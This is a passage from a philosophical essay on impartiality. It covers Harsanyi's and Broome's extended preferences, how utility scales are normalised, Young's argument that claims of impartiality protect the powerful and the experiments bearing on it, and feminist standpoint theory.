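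Harsanyi's argument has the same fault. Psychology might in principle supply one formula that derives everybody's extended preferences from their causes. But the formula would give a different ranking for each set of causes, so it would not provide a ranking that everyone shares. Broome prefers being an academic with an academic's values to being a financial adviser with an adviser's values, because he thinks an academic has a small chance of adding to knowledge. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. He knows what has shaped his values, but he still holds them when he thinks about lives in which he would not.

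Broome finds another argument for agreement in both Harsanyi and Kenneth Arrow. If I had all of another person's characteristics, nothing of me would be left, so her life would be exactly as good for me as it is for her. The same is true for anyone else who imagines living it. Broome accepts this but denies that everyone must therefore have the same preference, because the academic and the adviser give different weights to different goods, and he doubts that either is irrational, misinformed or objectively wrong.

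Philippe Mongin, who criticised the theorem premise by premise in 2001, also questioned the assumption that observers agree. Without that assumption, each observer still maximises a weighted average, but the weights depend on the observer. If the authority consulted two of Harsanyi's observers, one might rank the hedonist future above the religious one and the other might rank it below, even though both assumed a 1/n chance of being each person.

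### What follows if they differ

The disagreement also threatens the principle of acceptance. Greaves and Lederman adapt Broome's example to Olga, who values an academic life, and Neil, who values a banker's. Olga may think so little of a banker's tastes that, if she had to have them, she would still rather live as an academic and leave them frustrated. Members of the authority might feel the same about the hedonists. If one of them had to be a creature who wanted only simple pleasures, she might still prefer that somebody made her study. Perfect information wouldn't obviously remove that preference.

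The view that well-being consists in getting what you prefer has a problem. Suppose two people, A and B, each prefer situation w to situation z for themselves. Yet everybody, including A and B, would rather be A in z than B in w, and would rather be B in z than A in w. If we respect both each person's preferences about her own life and the preferences everyone shares, the ranking is circular. A in w is better off than A in z, who is better off than B in w, who is better off than B in z, who is better off than A in w.

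Greaves and Lederman consider two repairs. We might require rational people to prefer one life to another whenever it is at least as good. But if two rational people still disagree about a pair of lives, neither life can be better and the two cannot be equally good. In a large country there is probably someone who thinks education makes a life worse, and her disagreement alone would mean that a life with more education is not better than one with less. Alternatively, we might require rational preferences to match the facts about well-being exactly. All rational people then agree, but only because we don't count anyone who disagrees as rational. Greaves and Lederman compare this to the theory that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, where being rational includes believing the truths of arithmetic. Broad complained of much the same circularity.

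They conclude that extended preferences are a poor foundation for comparing people's well-being, although some such comparisons are plainly true. Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, blames the doctrine that we can learn about well-being only from preferences. A hedonist who compares quantities of pleasure, or a philosopher with a list of objective goods, doesn't need extended preferences. But an observer who uses either measure relies on her own theory of the good.

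Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, prove a limit on combining the observers' different rankings into one. They consider methods that follow unanimous preferences, treat individuals alike, and never rank x above y and y above z without ranking x above z. The methods must also compare two lives using only how people rank those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. If people's preferences can vary widely enough, every such method gives each person a veto, meaning that if she strictly prefers one life to another, the combined ranking cannot put the second above the first. Almost no two lives would then be comparable.

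Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up independence. One method that does so, the Kemeny–Young rule, chooses the ranking with the fewest total pairwise disagreements with the individual rankings. They think a version adapted to utilities is worth exploring, though they have not worked one out. Other methods put everyone's scores on a common scale. But if we accept such a scale, we can apply it to people's ordinary preferences and no longer need an observer who imagines being each of them.

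### Two even-handed scales with different answers

In an invented example, value systems A and B score four possible settlements, P, Q, R and S, and the authority wants to choose the one with the highest total. Utility scores have no natural unit, so the authority must first decide how to scale them. It could give each system the same range, from 0 for its worst settlement to 1 for its best. Or it could give each system the same variance by dividing its scores by their standard deviation, which is about 0.42 for A and 0.5 for B.

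| Settlement | A's score | B's score | Total with equal range | Total with equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.38 |
| Q | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.24 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Equal range picks Q and equal variance picks P. Both rules treat A and B alike, in that the totals would stay the same if the two systems exchanged scores. The authority therefore cannot use impartiality in this sense to choose between the rules.

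William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argue in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020) that equal variance is fairer, because it most plausibly gives every party an "equal say". Equal range uses only a system's best and worst scores. In the example, B puts two settlements at the top and two at the bottom, while A puts one at the top and the rest at or near the bottom. If we pick two settlements at random, B's scores for them therefore tend to differ more than A's, which gives B more influence over the difference between their totals. Variance is half the average squared difference between two scores drawn at random, so equalising it gives the two systems equal influence by that measure.

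I find this a fairly good argument for variance over range, but it doesn't show that variance is the only fair choice. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* lists other rules that satisfy a symmetry condition. One equalises the gap between a system's best score and its average, and in the example it picks Q. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a collaborator of MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord writes that their search for a principled scale "in a certain sense" failed.

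Both rules also depend on which other settlements are on the list. If we add a fifth settlement that A and B score the same as P, equal variance now picks Q, by 2.25 to 2.11, though nobody's preferences have changed. If we instead add a settlement that A scores at 0 and B at −1, B's range doubles. This halves B's preference for Q over P, and equal range switches from Q to P. Whoever draws up the list can therefore influence the result by adding options that nobody will choose. Greaves and Lederman say that including every possible option would help only if "possible" had clear enough boundaries, which they doubt.

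They also worry that more may be at stake for one party than for another. If Kate cares far more than John about the flavour of ice cream, a scale that gives them equal ranges over the flavours on offer misrepresents their preferences. So would a scale that made the third group's wish for revenge equal to the descendants' wish not to suffer. A defender of equal say can answer that the scale divides influence fairly when we have no better measure of the parties' stakes. That is reasonable for A and B, about whom we know only their scores, but we know much more than that about punishment.

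### Several verdicts or none

Firth's observer may be incoherent, if a being without any concerns cannot approve of anything. Harsanyi's observer is coherent, since a being could have the preferences that his theorem requires. But many different beings could meet that requirement, so it does not pick out a single observer. Similarly, if two people tie for tallest in a room, there is no single tallest person, but we can still say that both are taller than everyone else.

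In the example, S comes last on any scale that gives both systems some weight. Q always ranks above R, because A prefers it and B is indifferent. The choice between P and Q depends on the scale, and P ranks higher if A's scores count for more than about 1.11 times as much as B's. The authority could confidently reject R and S, but it would need some other reason to choose between P and Q. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, similarly models comparisons between people with an ordering that ranks some pairs of conditions and leaves others unranked. He argues that this fits people's intuitions. Most of us are sure that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, but much less sure how the academic compares with the financial adviser.

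Non-uniqueness is therefore much less damaging than incoherence. "More impartial" can still mean something, because a ruling that every acceptable observer would reject is worse than one that some would accept. But this depends on which observers count as acceptable. If Kawall's malevolent observer counts, the observers won't even be unanimous against punishing the descendants. Nearly everyone would exclude him, and the authority can do so without much worry. To get a unanimous verdict on the hedonists, though, it would have to exclude either the observers who think a life of simple pleasure is a waste or the ones who don't, and it can't do that without first deciding the petition.

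## The argument that claims of impartiality protect the powerful

Someone who grants that nobody is ever fully impartial can still hold that people ought to try to be. On this view impartiality is a regulative ideal, a goal that guides people although they never reach it. Young expected this reply and answered that trying to be impartial is itself harmful. She thought that when many people share this aim, it tends to protect those who already hold power, even if everyone is sincere.

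She called this effect ideological. A belief is ideological in her sense when it helps some people keep dominating or oppressing others, either by justifying the arrangement or by hiding the possibility of a freer one. True beliefs can do this as well as false ones. If the authority truthfully announced that nobody could overrule it, the announcement would keep the petitioners quiet. The charge is therefore separate from Young's argument that nobody can judge from outside every situation. It concerns the effects of believing in impartiality, so it needs evidence of those effects.

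### The neutral state and the impartial official

Young argued that belief in impartiality leads people to accept the idea of a neutral state, to accept decisions handed down from above, and to mistake the outlook of privileged groups for everyone's.

A neutral state would stand above society and settle conflicts between private interests. John Locke compared government to an umpire, and Hegel developed the idea most fully. He thought people pursue private interests in the market while the state expresses the interest of the whole. He doubted that the same person could serve both, so he wanted a separate class of civil servants. The state would select them by examination and pay them from public funds so that they had no private interest to serve. Citizens who had no part in making the rules could then trust that the rules expressed their own freedom.

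Young objected that a procedure which gives everyone the same formal chance to press a claim will usually favour whoever has more money, information and connections. Officials also have their own interests, and a career in government, like any other, gives them a partial view of society. Citizens who expect the state to take care of justice have less reason to think about anyone else's claims. She added that if people assume an impartial distributor already exists, the only question left to argue about is who should get what.

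The case of the three petitions illustrates her point well. People can easily argue at length about which share of the future each group should get without asking how the authority came to hold it, or why none of the petitioners sits on the authority.

The belief in impartial officials also helps societies that regard their members as equals to justify giving some people authority over others. Nobody in such a society can justify ruling others by claiming to be a better sort of person. If everyone has equal worth and can reason, it seems that people should decide together on the rules they live under. But if an impartial official reaches the decision that everyone affected would have reached in a respectful discussion among equals, the discussion adds nothing. On this view, the people affected may give evidence at a hearing, but the official decides because only she has no side. Young found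 the same reasoning in private firms, where managers who have risen by merit claim to see the interests of the organisation as a whole.

This criticism is harder to satisfy than the complaint that officials do not listen. The authority could listen patiently to every child in the closed religious community and still fit Young's description, because the children would have given information but had no say in the result.

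### How a particular outlook comes to look neutral

The remaining effect depends on a psychological mechanism. Suppose an official tries to set aside everything particular about herself and the case. To decide anything, she still needs beliefs about what people want, how they live and what they can reasonably put up with. Young thought the official's own history supplies these beliefs without her noticing. Because she has already tried to remove her assumptions, she takes the ones that remain for plain facts about human nature.

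If most officials come from privileged groups, those groups' experience becomes the standard, and people who live differently seem to fall short of it. When those people complain, officials hear a special interest arguing against the general interest. Young thought this could happen without anyone being selfish, just because privileged people misread other people's needs or failed to notice them.

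For example, a firm might hold all its training in the evening and promote whoever completes it. The managers have someone at home to look after their children, so the rule seems to them to treat everybody alike. When an employee without that help asks for daytime sessions, she seems to be asking for a favour, although the evening timetable already favours people who have help at home and never had to ask for it.

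Philosophers can make the same mistake. In *The Generalized and the Concrete Other*, an essay of the mid-1980s, Benhabib called theories "substitutionalist" if they treat the experience of propertied white men as everyone's. One of her examples is Hobbes's suggestion that we imagine men springing out of the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and with no ties to each other. Nobody in that picture has ever been a child or looked after one, so a theorist who starts from it will probably treat the care of children as outside justice. Benhabib wanted to keep universal principles, and she proposed an "interactive" universalism, in which people with different lives speak for themselves and look for norms that all of them can accept.

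Showing that a theorist had a certain kind of man in mind does not show which of his conclusions depend on that assumption. Rawls at first suggested that the people behind his veil of ignorance might be heads of families. This plainly affects what they would say about justice between husbands and wives, but its bearing on whether everyone should have freedom of conscience is much less obvious. Benhabib's charge is therefore a good reason for critics to examine a theory's conclusions one at a time.

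### Whether people who think themselves objective judge worse

Psychologists have found something like the last step of Young's mechanism. In two studies by Lee Ross and his co-authors, people more readily admitted to being biased in general than in any specific case. In two more, people thought that their own personal connection to an issue had made them better informed, but that such connections had biased those who disagreed with them. The researchers think this happens because we look for our own biases by introspection, which seldom reveals any, but judge other people by our theories about what makes people biased.

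An official with this habit would discount the employee's complaint about evening training because the employee has children, and the employee would discount the official's view because the official does not have to look after his own children. Everybody seems to have the habit, including people who have never aimed at a view from nowhere, but it protects the official only because he has the power to decide.

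Young needs the stronger claim that believing in one's own objectivity makes one's judgments worse. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested this in *I Think It, Therefore It's True* (2007). Some participants first agreed with flattering statements about how rationally they made decisions. All participants then evaluated a man or a woman for a job. Those who had just thought about their own objectivity discriminated more against women. The increase appeared among participants who held strong gender stereotypes and among those whom the experimenters had subtly reminded of such stereotypes. Uhlmann and Cohen proposed that feeling objective makes people trust whatever thoughts come to mind, including stereotypes.

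In *Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity*, Lindner, Graser and Nosek (2014) adapted the design to age. Their 1,590 participants, volunteers from a research website, read about a marketing job at a trendy company and a male applicant described as either 31 or 54. Before rating him, one group answered five questions about their objectivity, such as whether they weighed all the evidence even-handedly, and another answered five about being occasionally biased, which the researchers hoped would make them more careful. A control group rated him first and then answered one of the questionnaires.

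| Questionnaire before the decision | Rating of the applicant aged 31 | Rating of the applicant aged 54 | Preference for the younger man (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About being objective | 4.23 | 3.95 | 0.28 |
| About being biased | 4.18 | 3.97 | 0.21 |
| None | 4.00 | 4.07 | −0.07 |

People who had thought about their objectivity preferred the younger man, and the control group had no significant preference. But people who had thought about being biased also preferred him, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire about bias backfired. On average, 96 per cent of participants agreed at least slightly with the statements that they were objective, while only 47 per cent did so for the mild statements that they could be biased. Many people in the second group may therefore have spent the questionnaire denying that they were biased, and so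 reassured themselves.

That is plausible, but the researchers adopted it after their prediction had failed. The results would fit equally well if any questions about how people make decisions led them to rely more on stereotypes. The first questionnaire also did not make anyone feel more objective, since its average score was 1.38 before the hiring decision and 1.39 after it, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. If it affected their decisions, it did so by bringing to mind a belief they already had. And the effect was small. The questionnaires' influence on the age gap accounted for about 0.6 per cent of the variation in ratings. (The paper gives its significance as p = .001, but the reported F of 4.67 corresponds to a value just under .01.)

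Another part of the experiment supports Young more directly. Half the participants also read a sentence reminding them that the law forbids hiring managers to discriminate by age, race, sex and other characteristics. They rated both applicants slightly higher than the other half did, but the gap between the young and the old man did not shrink. They also said that the applicant's expertise had mattered more to them and his age less. The reminder of the official norm of fairness thus changed the reasons people gave without making their choices between the two men any fairer, which is close to what Young meant when she said that the ideal masks partiality.

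*Effects of self-perceived objectivity on hiring decisions* reports a failed direct replication of Uhlmann and Cohen's second experiment, conducted with male university students in Japan. In the original, men with strong stereotypes who had thought about their objectivity rated male applicants above female ones. The Japanese researchers found no significant effects. They suggest that the result may depend on how powerful participants feel, how long the questionnaire's influence lasts, and participants' sex. A null result in one student population doesn't refute the original finding, but the finding is not established for officials in general.

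### Merit at work

Castilla and Benard (2010), in *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations*, studied institutions that advertise their fairness. Across three experiments, 445 people with managerial experience read about a company and its employees, then recommended bonuses, promotions and dismissals. Some read that the company's core values emphasised merit, and others read a different description. In all three experiments, participants who read that the company valued merit recommended a larger bonus for a man than for a woman with an equally good performance review.

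Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, an American magazine, adds that these managers paid the high-performing man more than a mediocre man, but performance made no difference to what they paid women. The company's talk of merit thus led managers to reward merit only in men. The effect was clearer in bonuses, which are usually private, than in more visible decisions such as promotions, which suggests that managers discriminate less when they expect somebody to see the result.

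Quartz reports that managers who had read about merit gave the man $46 more, while those in the comparison group, who had not, gave the woman $51 more. If those figures are right, neither group treated equal performers equally, and the gaps were about the same size in opposite directions. Perhaps managers normally correct for prejudice against women, or overcorrect, and stop when the company assures them that its system is fair. That would support Young, who was concerned with who loses from such assurances, but it is a weaker claim than that managers judge fairly until somebody mentions merit.

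Evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. American University's *The Dark Side of Meritocracy?* describes research by John Marvel, who argues that performance pay and a results-based culture together produce unequal pay by race and gender in US federal agencies. Agencies do not adopt such cultures at random, so some other feature of those agencies might explain the unequal pay.

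The direction of the bias is also less predictable than is assumed in these studies. *REVERSAL* reports three experiments that repeated a famous study of hiring in science with nearly identical methods and much greater statistical power. The original study found bias against women, but all three repetitions found bias against men. The experiments did not vary how objective participants felt, so they don't test Uhlmann and Cohen's idea. But if overconfident people act on whatever prejudices they have, overconfidence will favour the privileged only where those prejudices favour them.

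None of these experiments compared people who aim at impartiality with people who have given it up and instead answer to those they judge. Young's proposal depends on that comparison. The evidence so far supports a narrower warning that people who feel objective, or who work for an institution that calls itself objective, sometimes discriminate more, and that an official statement in favour of fairness may do nothing to stop them.

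### What moved people on slavery

Elizabeth Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, supports a similar warning with the history of the American movement to abolish slavery. Abolitionists had a simple impartial argument in the Golden Rule, the principle that people should treat others as they would want to be treated. By that rule, slavery seems plainly wrong, since no slaveholder wanted to be a slave. Anderson argues that this and similar arguments did little to persuade people whose moral outlook had been distorted by racism and social hierarchy.

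Defenders of slavery had a reply to the argument from the Golden Rule. In 1822 the Baptist minister Richard Furman wrote to the governor of South Carolina that a father may want his son to obey him, but that the Golden Rule does not therefore require the father to obey his son. Furman thought the rule governed conduct within a rightful order and was no objection to the order itself. A slaveholder who reasoned this way could imagine himself in a slave's place, conclude that he would want a kind master, and believe he had followed the rule. He would still be assuming that slavery was rightful, as Young's mechanism predicts.

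Anderson attributes progress to two practices that philosophers tend to neglect: contention, or disruptive collective action that unsettles the norms people live by, and the inclusion of the oppressed, so that they make claims in their own name. A philosopher considering slavery in his study asks whether it is justified for "them", but someone who faces a person demanding her freedom has to answer *her*, and in answering he begins to treat her as having the authority to demand reasons. Anderson concludes that moral inquiry should draw on history and social science to find out which practices correct bias.

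The history of slavery is good evidence that a correct argument can leave powerful people unmoved for a very long time. It is weaker evidence about what eventually moved them, because many things happened at once, including a civil war, and we cannot know what would have happened without the antislavery sermons. Arguments that failed to persuade slaveholders may also have persuaded other people to become abolitionists and fight slavery.

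Contention also works for bad causes. Slaveholders organised, disrupted and finally seceded, and their success would not have shown that they were right. Anderson's emphasis on inclusion partly answers this difficulty, since slaveholders were always heard and enslaved people were not. But that exclusion matters because the interests of enslaved people count as much as anybody else's, which is what the Golden Rule was supposed to express. The rule could be a correct account of what was wrong with slavery even though slaveholders could not be trusted to apply it.

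### Abstraction, listening and misuse

In *Abstraction, Idealization and Ideology in Ethics* (1987), Onora O'Neill replies that critics have confused abstraction with idealisation. A theorist abstracts when she leaves something out and makes no claim that depends on it. She idealises when she assumes something false and usually flattering, such as that people are fully rational, independent of one another and indifferent to what others have. All reasoning involves abstraction, and a rule that does not mention age applies to people of every age. But a rule written as if everyone were a healthy adult misdescribes those who are not, and makes them appear to be defective versions of the ideal. On this account, Hobbes went wrong by imagining that people spring up like mushrooms, with no family ties, when he could have simply left those ties out.

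This repair answers the charge that general principles must favour somebody simply because they are general, but it does less to answer Young's psychological point. She could agree that omitting particulars is logically harmless and reply that people who do so still tend to picture a particular person without noticing. Abstraction can also do harm by itself when the omitted fact matters. For example, the authority might rule that any adult in the closed community may leave on request. The rule assumes nothing false about anyone, but it omits the fact that a person who has never had money or met outsiders can hardly use it.

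Garrett (2014), in *Recovering an Ideal*, argues that the feminist critique holds only if people confuse impartiality with objectivity, the distant view from nowhere, and think of politics purely as expression. He finds this view of politics in the theorists whom Young and Carole Pateman attacked. Hobbes's subjects consent once and then fall silent, Locke's citizens bring complaints to the umpire, and Rousseau wanted citizens to vote without first communicating with one another. If political life consists of stating views, others can exclude anyone whose view seems too partial. Garrett thinks that modern democracies also value listening, and that an impartial person takes in other people's perspectives by listening to them. He finds Hannah Arendt's idea of training the imagination "to go visiting" insufficient, because a clever speaker can appear to have considered everyone's perspective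 without having done so.

His version of impartiality is attractive because it comes in degrees, places demands on the powerful instead of making the weak pass a test to take part, and fits the evidence that asking people what they think works better than imagining it. But he concedes most of what Young wanted, and his version doesn't answer her complaint about hierarchy, because officials who listen well can still keep the decision to themselves. Garrett's claim that the critique no longer applies to contemporary democracies also seems too generous to them, since Young was describing the bureaucracies and workplaces of the United States in her own time as well as Rousseau's theories.

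The simplest reply is that misuse of an ideal does not refute it. A merchant who uses false weights gives us no reason to doubt that some things weigh more than others, and his customers can accuse him only because they believe that some do. Young's complaint that officials let one group's outlook decide matters for everyone seems to rely on the ideal of impartiality in the same way. (She also holds that every outlook is partial, so her singling out this bias raises a version of the bias paradox.) People have also used the ideal to hold their rulers to account. Proof that a judge favoured his cousin can end his career, though it would not have embarrassed a king who claimed to rule by divine right.

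Young would answer that she was describing a regular failure among honest people, not occasional cheating. She thought that aiming at impartiality keeps them from seeing that they have fallen short of it. If she is right, impartiality may still be the correct standard, just as sleep is still worth having even though people who try hard to fall asleep often stay awake. But the authority would need arrangements that reduce the damage from its members' partiality.

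### Fairness without an impartial judge

Young proposed replacing impartiality with what she called public fairness, which people reach through discussion while speaking openly from their different positions. She distinguished this from bargaining between interest groups, which she objected to because it mostly happens out of public view, where each party can pursue its own gain without having to answer anyone else's claim.

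She called the setting for these discussions a heterogeneous public, where people show their differences and others respect them even if they do not understand them. Nobody there may force a person, or any aspect of a person's life, into privacy, and nobody may rule out a social practice in advance as unsuitable for public discussion. She had in mind the view that homosexuals may live as they like if they keep it hidden, and the former belief that violence against wives was too private to discuss. Individuals could still keep others out of their own affairs, but an institution could claim privacy only as far as this protected the privacy of individuals. The closed community therefore could not refuse to discuss how it raises children by calling this its own business, since the children are individuals too.

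Public fairness also requires that every group affected by a decision has a voice and a vote. Young went further and claimed that if we give up the ideal of impartiality, there is no moral justification for making collective decisions undemocratically. She seems to reason that people may rule their equals only if they are impartial, and that since nobody is impartial, equals must rule themselves together.

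The first premise is too strong. People accept a surgeon's decisions in an operating theatre because of her skill, and a club's treasurer may decide alone because the members chose her and can remove her. A constitutional court may overrule a majority to protect a minority that would lose every vote. The only impartiality these justifications require is that the decision-maker not use her position to favour herself or her friends. Young refuted the claim to perfect impartiality, but her argument here depends on the further claim that no official is impartial enough to meet this requirement.

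Democratic decisions are also open to Young's own criticism. Voters see things from a particular social position, as officials do, and a privileged majority can outvote everyone else while sincerely believing that it speaks for the whole. Young expected that people would be more likely to arrive at just norms if they had to confront and listen to one another. That is a reasonable hope, but if predicted results can justify democracy, they could in principle justify some other procedure where it did better. She could instead say that everyone is entitled to a vote whatever the results, because all persons have equal moral worth. She did believe this, but it amounts to saying that a fair procedure must not favour anyone on irrelevant grounds, which makes the ideal of impartiality the reason for having a vote at all.

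The three petitions also raise problems for the rule that everyone affected should vote. The descendants whom the third group wants to punish do not exist yet, and neither do most of the hedonists' contented minds. If those minds could vote once they existed, the hedonists could win any election by creating enough of them. Before the first vote, somebody has to decide who counts as affected and who may speak for people who cannot attend. Young's argument shows that an unelected authority cannot defend its power to make that decision merely by saying that it is impartial, since people in its position would believe this whether or not it was true. The argument leaves open whether such an authority could be entitled to decide on other grounds.

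## Feminist standpoint theory and the claim that some positions see more

Young argued that privileged people easily mistake their own outlook for everybody's. Feminist standpoint theorists go further and hold that people low in a hierarchy are often better placed to understand it than people at the top. If they are right, an authority that gave every viewpoint the same attention would be making a mistake. Giving some viewpoints more attention need not be favouritism. A doctor asks the patient where it hurts, rather than the patient's neighbour, because the patient is the one in a position to know. It is less obvious that a social position can give people a comparable advantage, or that it would help them judge values as well as facts.

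### Three separate claims

The idea goes back to Hegel, who thought that the relation between a master and a slave is easier to understand from the slave's side. Marx, Engels and Georg Lukács applied it to factory workers, and in the 1970s several feminists began to apply it to women. In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993), the philosopher Sandra Harding points out that Hegel was not a slave and the Marxists were not factory workers. So from the start, people could think from a group's position without belonging to it.

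Standpoint theorists start from the claim that knowledge is situated, meaning that what people know depends partly on their social position and the lives they lead. Briana Toole's *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood* (2023) traces this claim to several texts, including Nancy Hartsock's *The Feminist Standpoint* (1983). Hartsock adapted Marx's view that people's work shapes what they can understand, applying it to the work of raising children and caring for bodies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* gives an example from Terri Elliott, in which one person walks up to a building and sees the entrance, while another arrives in a wheelchair and sees a flight of stairs with no ramp.

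Donna Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, called the opposite idea the "god trick" of "seeing everything from nowhere". One of her examples was the colour photographs of distant planets in a book about *National Geographic* magazine. Readers can feel that they are looking straight at the planet, although somebody assembled the images from digitised signals. Haraway argued that everyone sees in some particular way, and that people who hide how they see cannot be held accountable for it. She accused relativists of the same trick, because treating all views as equally good also avoids taking a position. She still wanted accounts of the world to be accurate, as a picture of Jupiter can be even though it depends on an instrument.

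Standpoint theorists also claim that a standpoint is an achievement, a critical understanding that people work out together by reflecting on their position in society, usually while trying to change it. This differs from a perspective, which everybody has just by occupying some position. Alison Wylie's 2003 essay *Why Standpoint Matters*, the usual reference for this claim, describes a standpoint as an awareness of how one's position affects what one knows. For example, a woman may notice that her colleagues talk over her without having worked out that they do the same to other women, or that this affects who gets promoted.

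Finally, they claim that starting from the lives of marginalised people gives inquirers an advantage on some questions. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins wrote in 1986 about the "outsider within". Black women academics are insiders as scholars and outsiders as Black women, so they may notice assumptions that their colleagues take for granted. Harding's claim was narrower than critics often suppose. She held that marginalised lives supply good questions, but that the answers may lie elsewhere, often in the decisions of policymakers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* reports Wylie's finding that by 2003 feminist epistemologists agreed that no standpoint is automatically privileged, and held only that outsiders within sometimes have an advantage in solving particular problems.

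People can accept some of these claims without the others. For example, someone might agree that all knowledge is situated but think that every situation is equally limiting. Harding denied that all situations are equally limiting, and most of the controversy is about whether she was justified in denying it.

### Strong objectivity as a procedure

Ordinary scientific method already removes some kinds of bias. When several teams repeat an experiment, results affected by one team's hopes will stand out. Harding observes that this works only for values on which the researchers differ. If they all share an assumption, every repetition will contain it. Friedman's proposal to test for biases we can name also misses shared assumptions that no one has recognized.

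Harding's remedy is strong objectivity, the demand that inquirers examine their own social position and assumptions as critically as they examine their subject. She does not number the steps, but they come to this:

1. Start from the daily lives of people whom the existing research has neglected, and ask what the accepted account fails to explain about those lives.
2. Ask what it was about the researchers' own position that kept them from noticing. Harding wants them to check every stage, from the choice of problem and the design of the study to the sorting of data and the decision to stop.
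3. Change the categories or the questions accordingly.
4. Look for the answers wherever the evidence is, including among powerful people.

Harding takes an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Suppose researchers want to know who does the work in a town, and they count people by occupation. A woman who spends her day feeding children, washing her father-in-law and cleaning the house is recorded as not working. If the researchers start from her day, they have to ask why the survey missed her work. Smith's explanation is that women who do such work free men in the ruling groups to think about abstract matters, and that the better the women do it, the less those men notice it as work, so it comes to look like something women do by nature. The researchers might then ask everyone to record what they do hour by hour. To explain why women do most of the unpaid work, they may need to study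 wages, tax rules and employers' schedules, which the woman may know little about. They still have to test their answer in the usual way, even though the question came from her life.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an article in which Wylie and Lynn Hankinson Nelson describe archaeologists who paid attention to gender when they studied nets, baskets and skeletal remains. These archaeologists widened the evidence available to the field and led others to re-examine accepted hypotheses.

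Such cases show that new questions improved the research, but not why. *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage* (Jeong 2024) compares two causal theories that feminists use, often without stating them, to argue for bringing more women and subordinated people into science. A mixed group may do better because its members differ, or because its subordinated members see more. The difference matters in practice because, if variety is the cause, a committee made up entirely of activists would benefit from adding a banker.

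### Why people at the bottom might see more

Dominated people may see more partly because they have to understand those who dominate them. A servant may lose her job if she misreads her employer's mood, but her employer loses very little by misreading hers. The writer bell hooks recalled that Black people in her small Kentucky town looked "both from the outside in and from the inside out". In New Zealand, Māori had to learn English, but the colonists could manage without learning Māori.

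Dominated people also have less reason to defend the arrangement. Those who benefit from it often prefer not to look closely at the harm it does, and they may sincerely believe the excuses they make for it, as many slaveholders did. Toole adds that repeated experience trains attention. Someone who has often met a certain kind of slight learns to recognise it quickly, as a mechanic learns to hear a fault in an engine.

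These are good reasons, but they apply only to what people need to know and have the chance to find out. A servant may know her employer's temper thoroughly but know nothing about his investments, which may do more to explain her wages. Miranda Fricker argues in *Epistemic Oppression and Epistemic Privilege* (1999) that the powerful have an unfair advantage in shaping how people understand the social world. If they supply the concepts that everyone uses, a woman may go through something for years without a word for it. Uma Narayan warns that living in two worlds has a "dark side", since people may cope by imitating the dominant group or by hiding part of themselves.

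Subordination can therefore give people evidence while depriving them of the schooling, concepts or confidence to use it. This is why standpoint theorists insist that a standpoint has to be achieved. It also means that nobody can tell by reasoning alone whether a particular group is, on balance, better or worse informed.

### How far the advantage can be relied on

Toole tries to explain the advantage by comparing it to a disagreement over a restaurant bill. Two friends work out their shares in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. If they have the same evidence and are equally good at arithmetic, they are epistemic peers, meaning that they are equally likely to be right. But if one has drunk too much, or hasn't looked at the bill, the other has an advantage. For Toole, a person has an epistemic advantage over someone else on a question if she has more relevant evidence or is better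 at handling it. Toole thinks oppressed people tend to have both kinds of advantage on questions about their oppression.

Because Toole's definition joins its two conditions with "or", two people can each have an advantage over the other. If the friend who has seen the bill is also the one who is drunk, we can't use the definition to decide whom to believe. People who disagree about social questions are often in this position. For example, a tenant knows what her building is like in winter, and a housing inspector has seen two hundred buildings. The definition works only if the person who is better placed on one condition is at least equal on the other.

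Toole distinguishes the advantage of a social location, which she thinks only marginalised people have, from the privilege of a standpoint, which she thinks anyone can acquire through consciousness-raising. In consciousness-raising, people meet, compare their experiences and look for a pattern. She likens this to professional training. A patient notices that she is flushed and anxious and that her heart is beating fast, and a doctor infers high blood pressure from these symptoms. Similarly, people who have learned the concept of colourism (prejudice in favour of lighter skin) notice that light-skinned Black actresses appear on magazine covers more often than darker-skinned ones.

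The comparison explains how training can help people see more, but it doesn't show that this training does. Astrologers also study for years, acquire a rich set of concepts and notice things that other people miss. We trust doctors because patients who follow their advice recover more often. The claim about magazine covers passes a similar test, since anybody can count the covers. Toole holds that consciousness-raising is sufficient for epistemic privilege, and describes it as a triumph over bad ideology. If only successful cases count as consciousness-raising, then its sufficiency is true by definition, and an outsider still needs a way to distinguish a successful case from a group of people who have talked one another into a mistake.

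Lidal Dror, whose work Toole discusses, defends the more modest view that oppressed people *tend* to know more about how their oppression works because they tend to have more relevant experience and stronger motives to understand it. This advantage is contingent, since others can gain the same knowledge by listening and studying, except perhaps where it depends on what the experience feels like. Dror's account seems more plausible than Toole's claim that marginalisation is necessary for the advantage. By her own definition, a comfortable historian who has spent decades in the archives of a slave port could have more evidence about the slave trade as a whole than any one of its victims had.

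Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, criticises the opposite mistake, which she calls the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis. This is the view that there are strong limits on what privileged people can know about oppression they have not experienced. Tilton objects that it gives them an excuse to stay ignorant. A member of the authority who announced that she could never understand the children of the closed community might sound humble, but she would also be excusing herself from finding out about them.

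If the advantage is contingent, it is a better reason to ask people for evidence than to defer to them. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, a blog post about the norms of inquiry, distinguishes seeking evidence from the oppressed from deferring to them completely, and leaves open whether there are moral reasons for something closer to deference. It adds that social location can serve as a proxy when we can't observe what people know. Using that proxy is sensible at the start of an inquiry. The authority should probably speak to the community's children before its neighbours, but once it has their evidence, it can judge that evidence directly and no longer needs the proxy.

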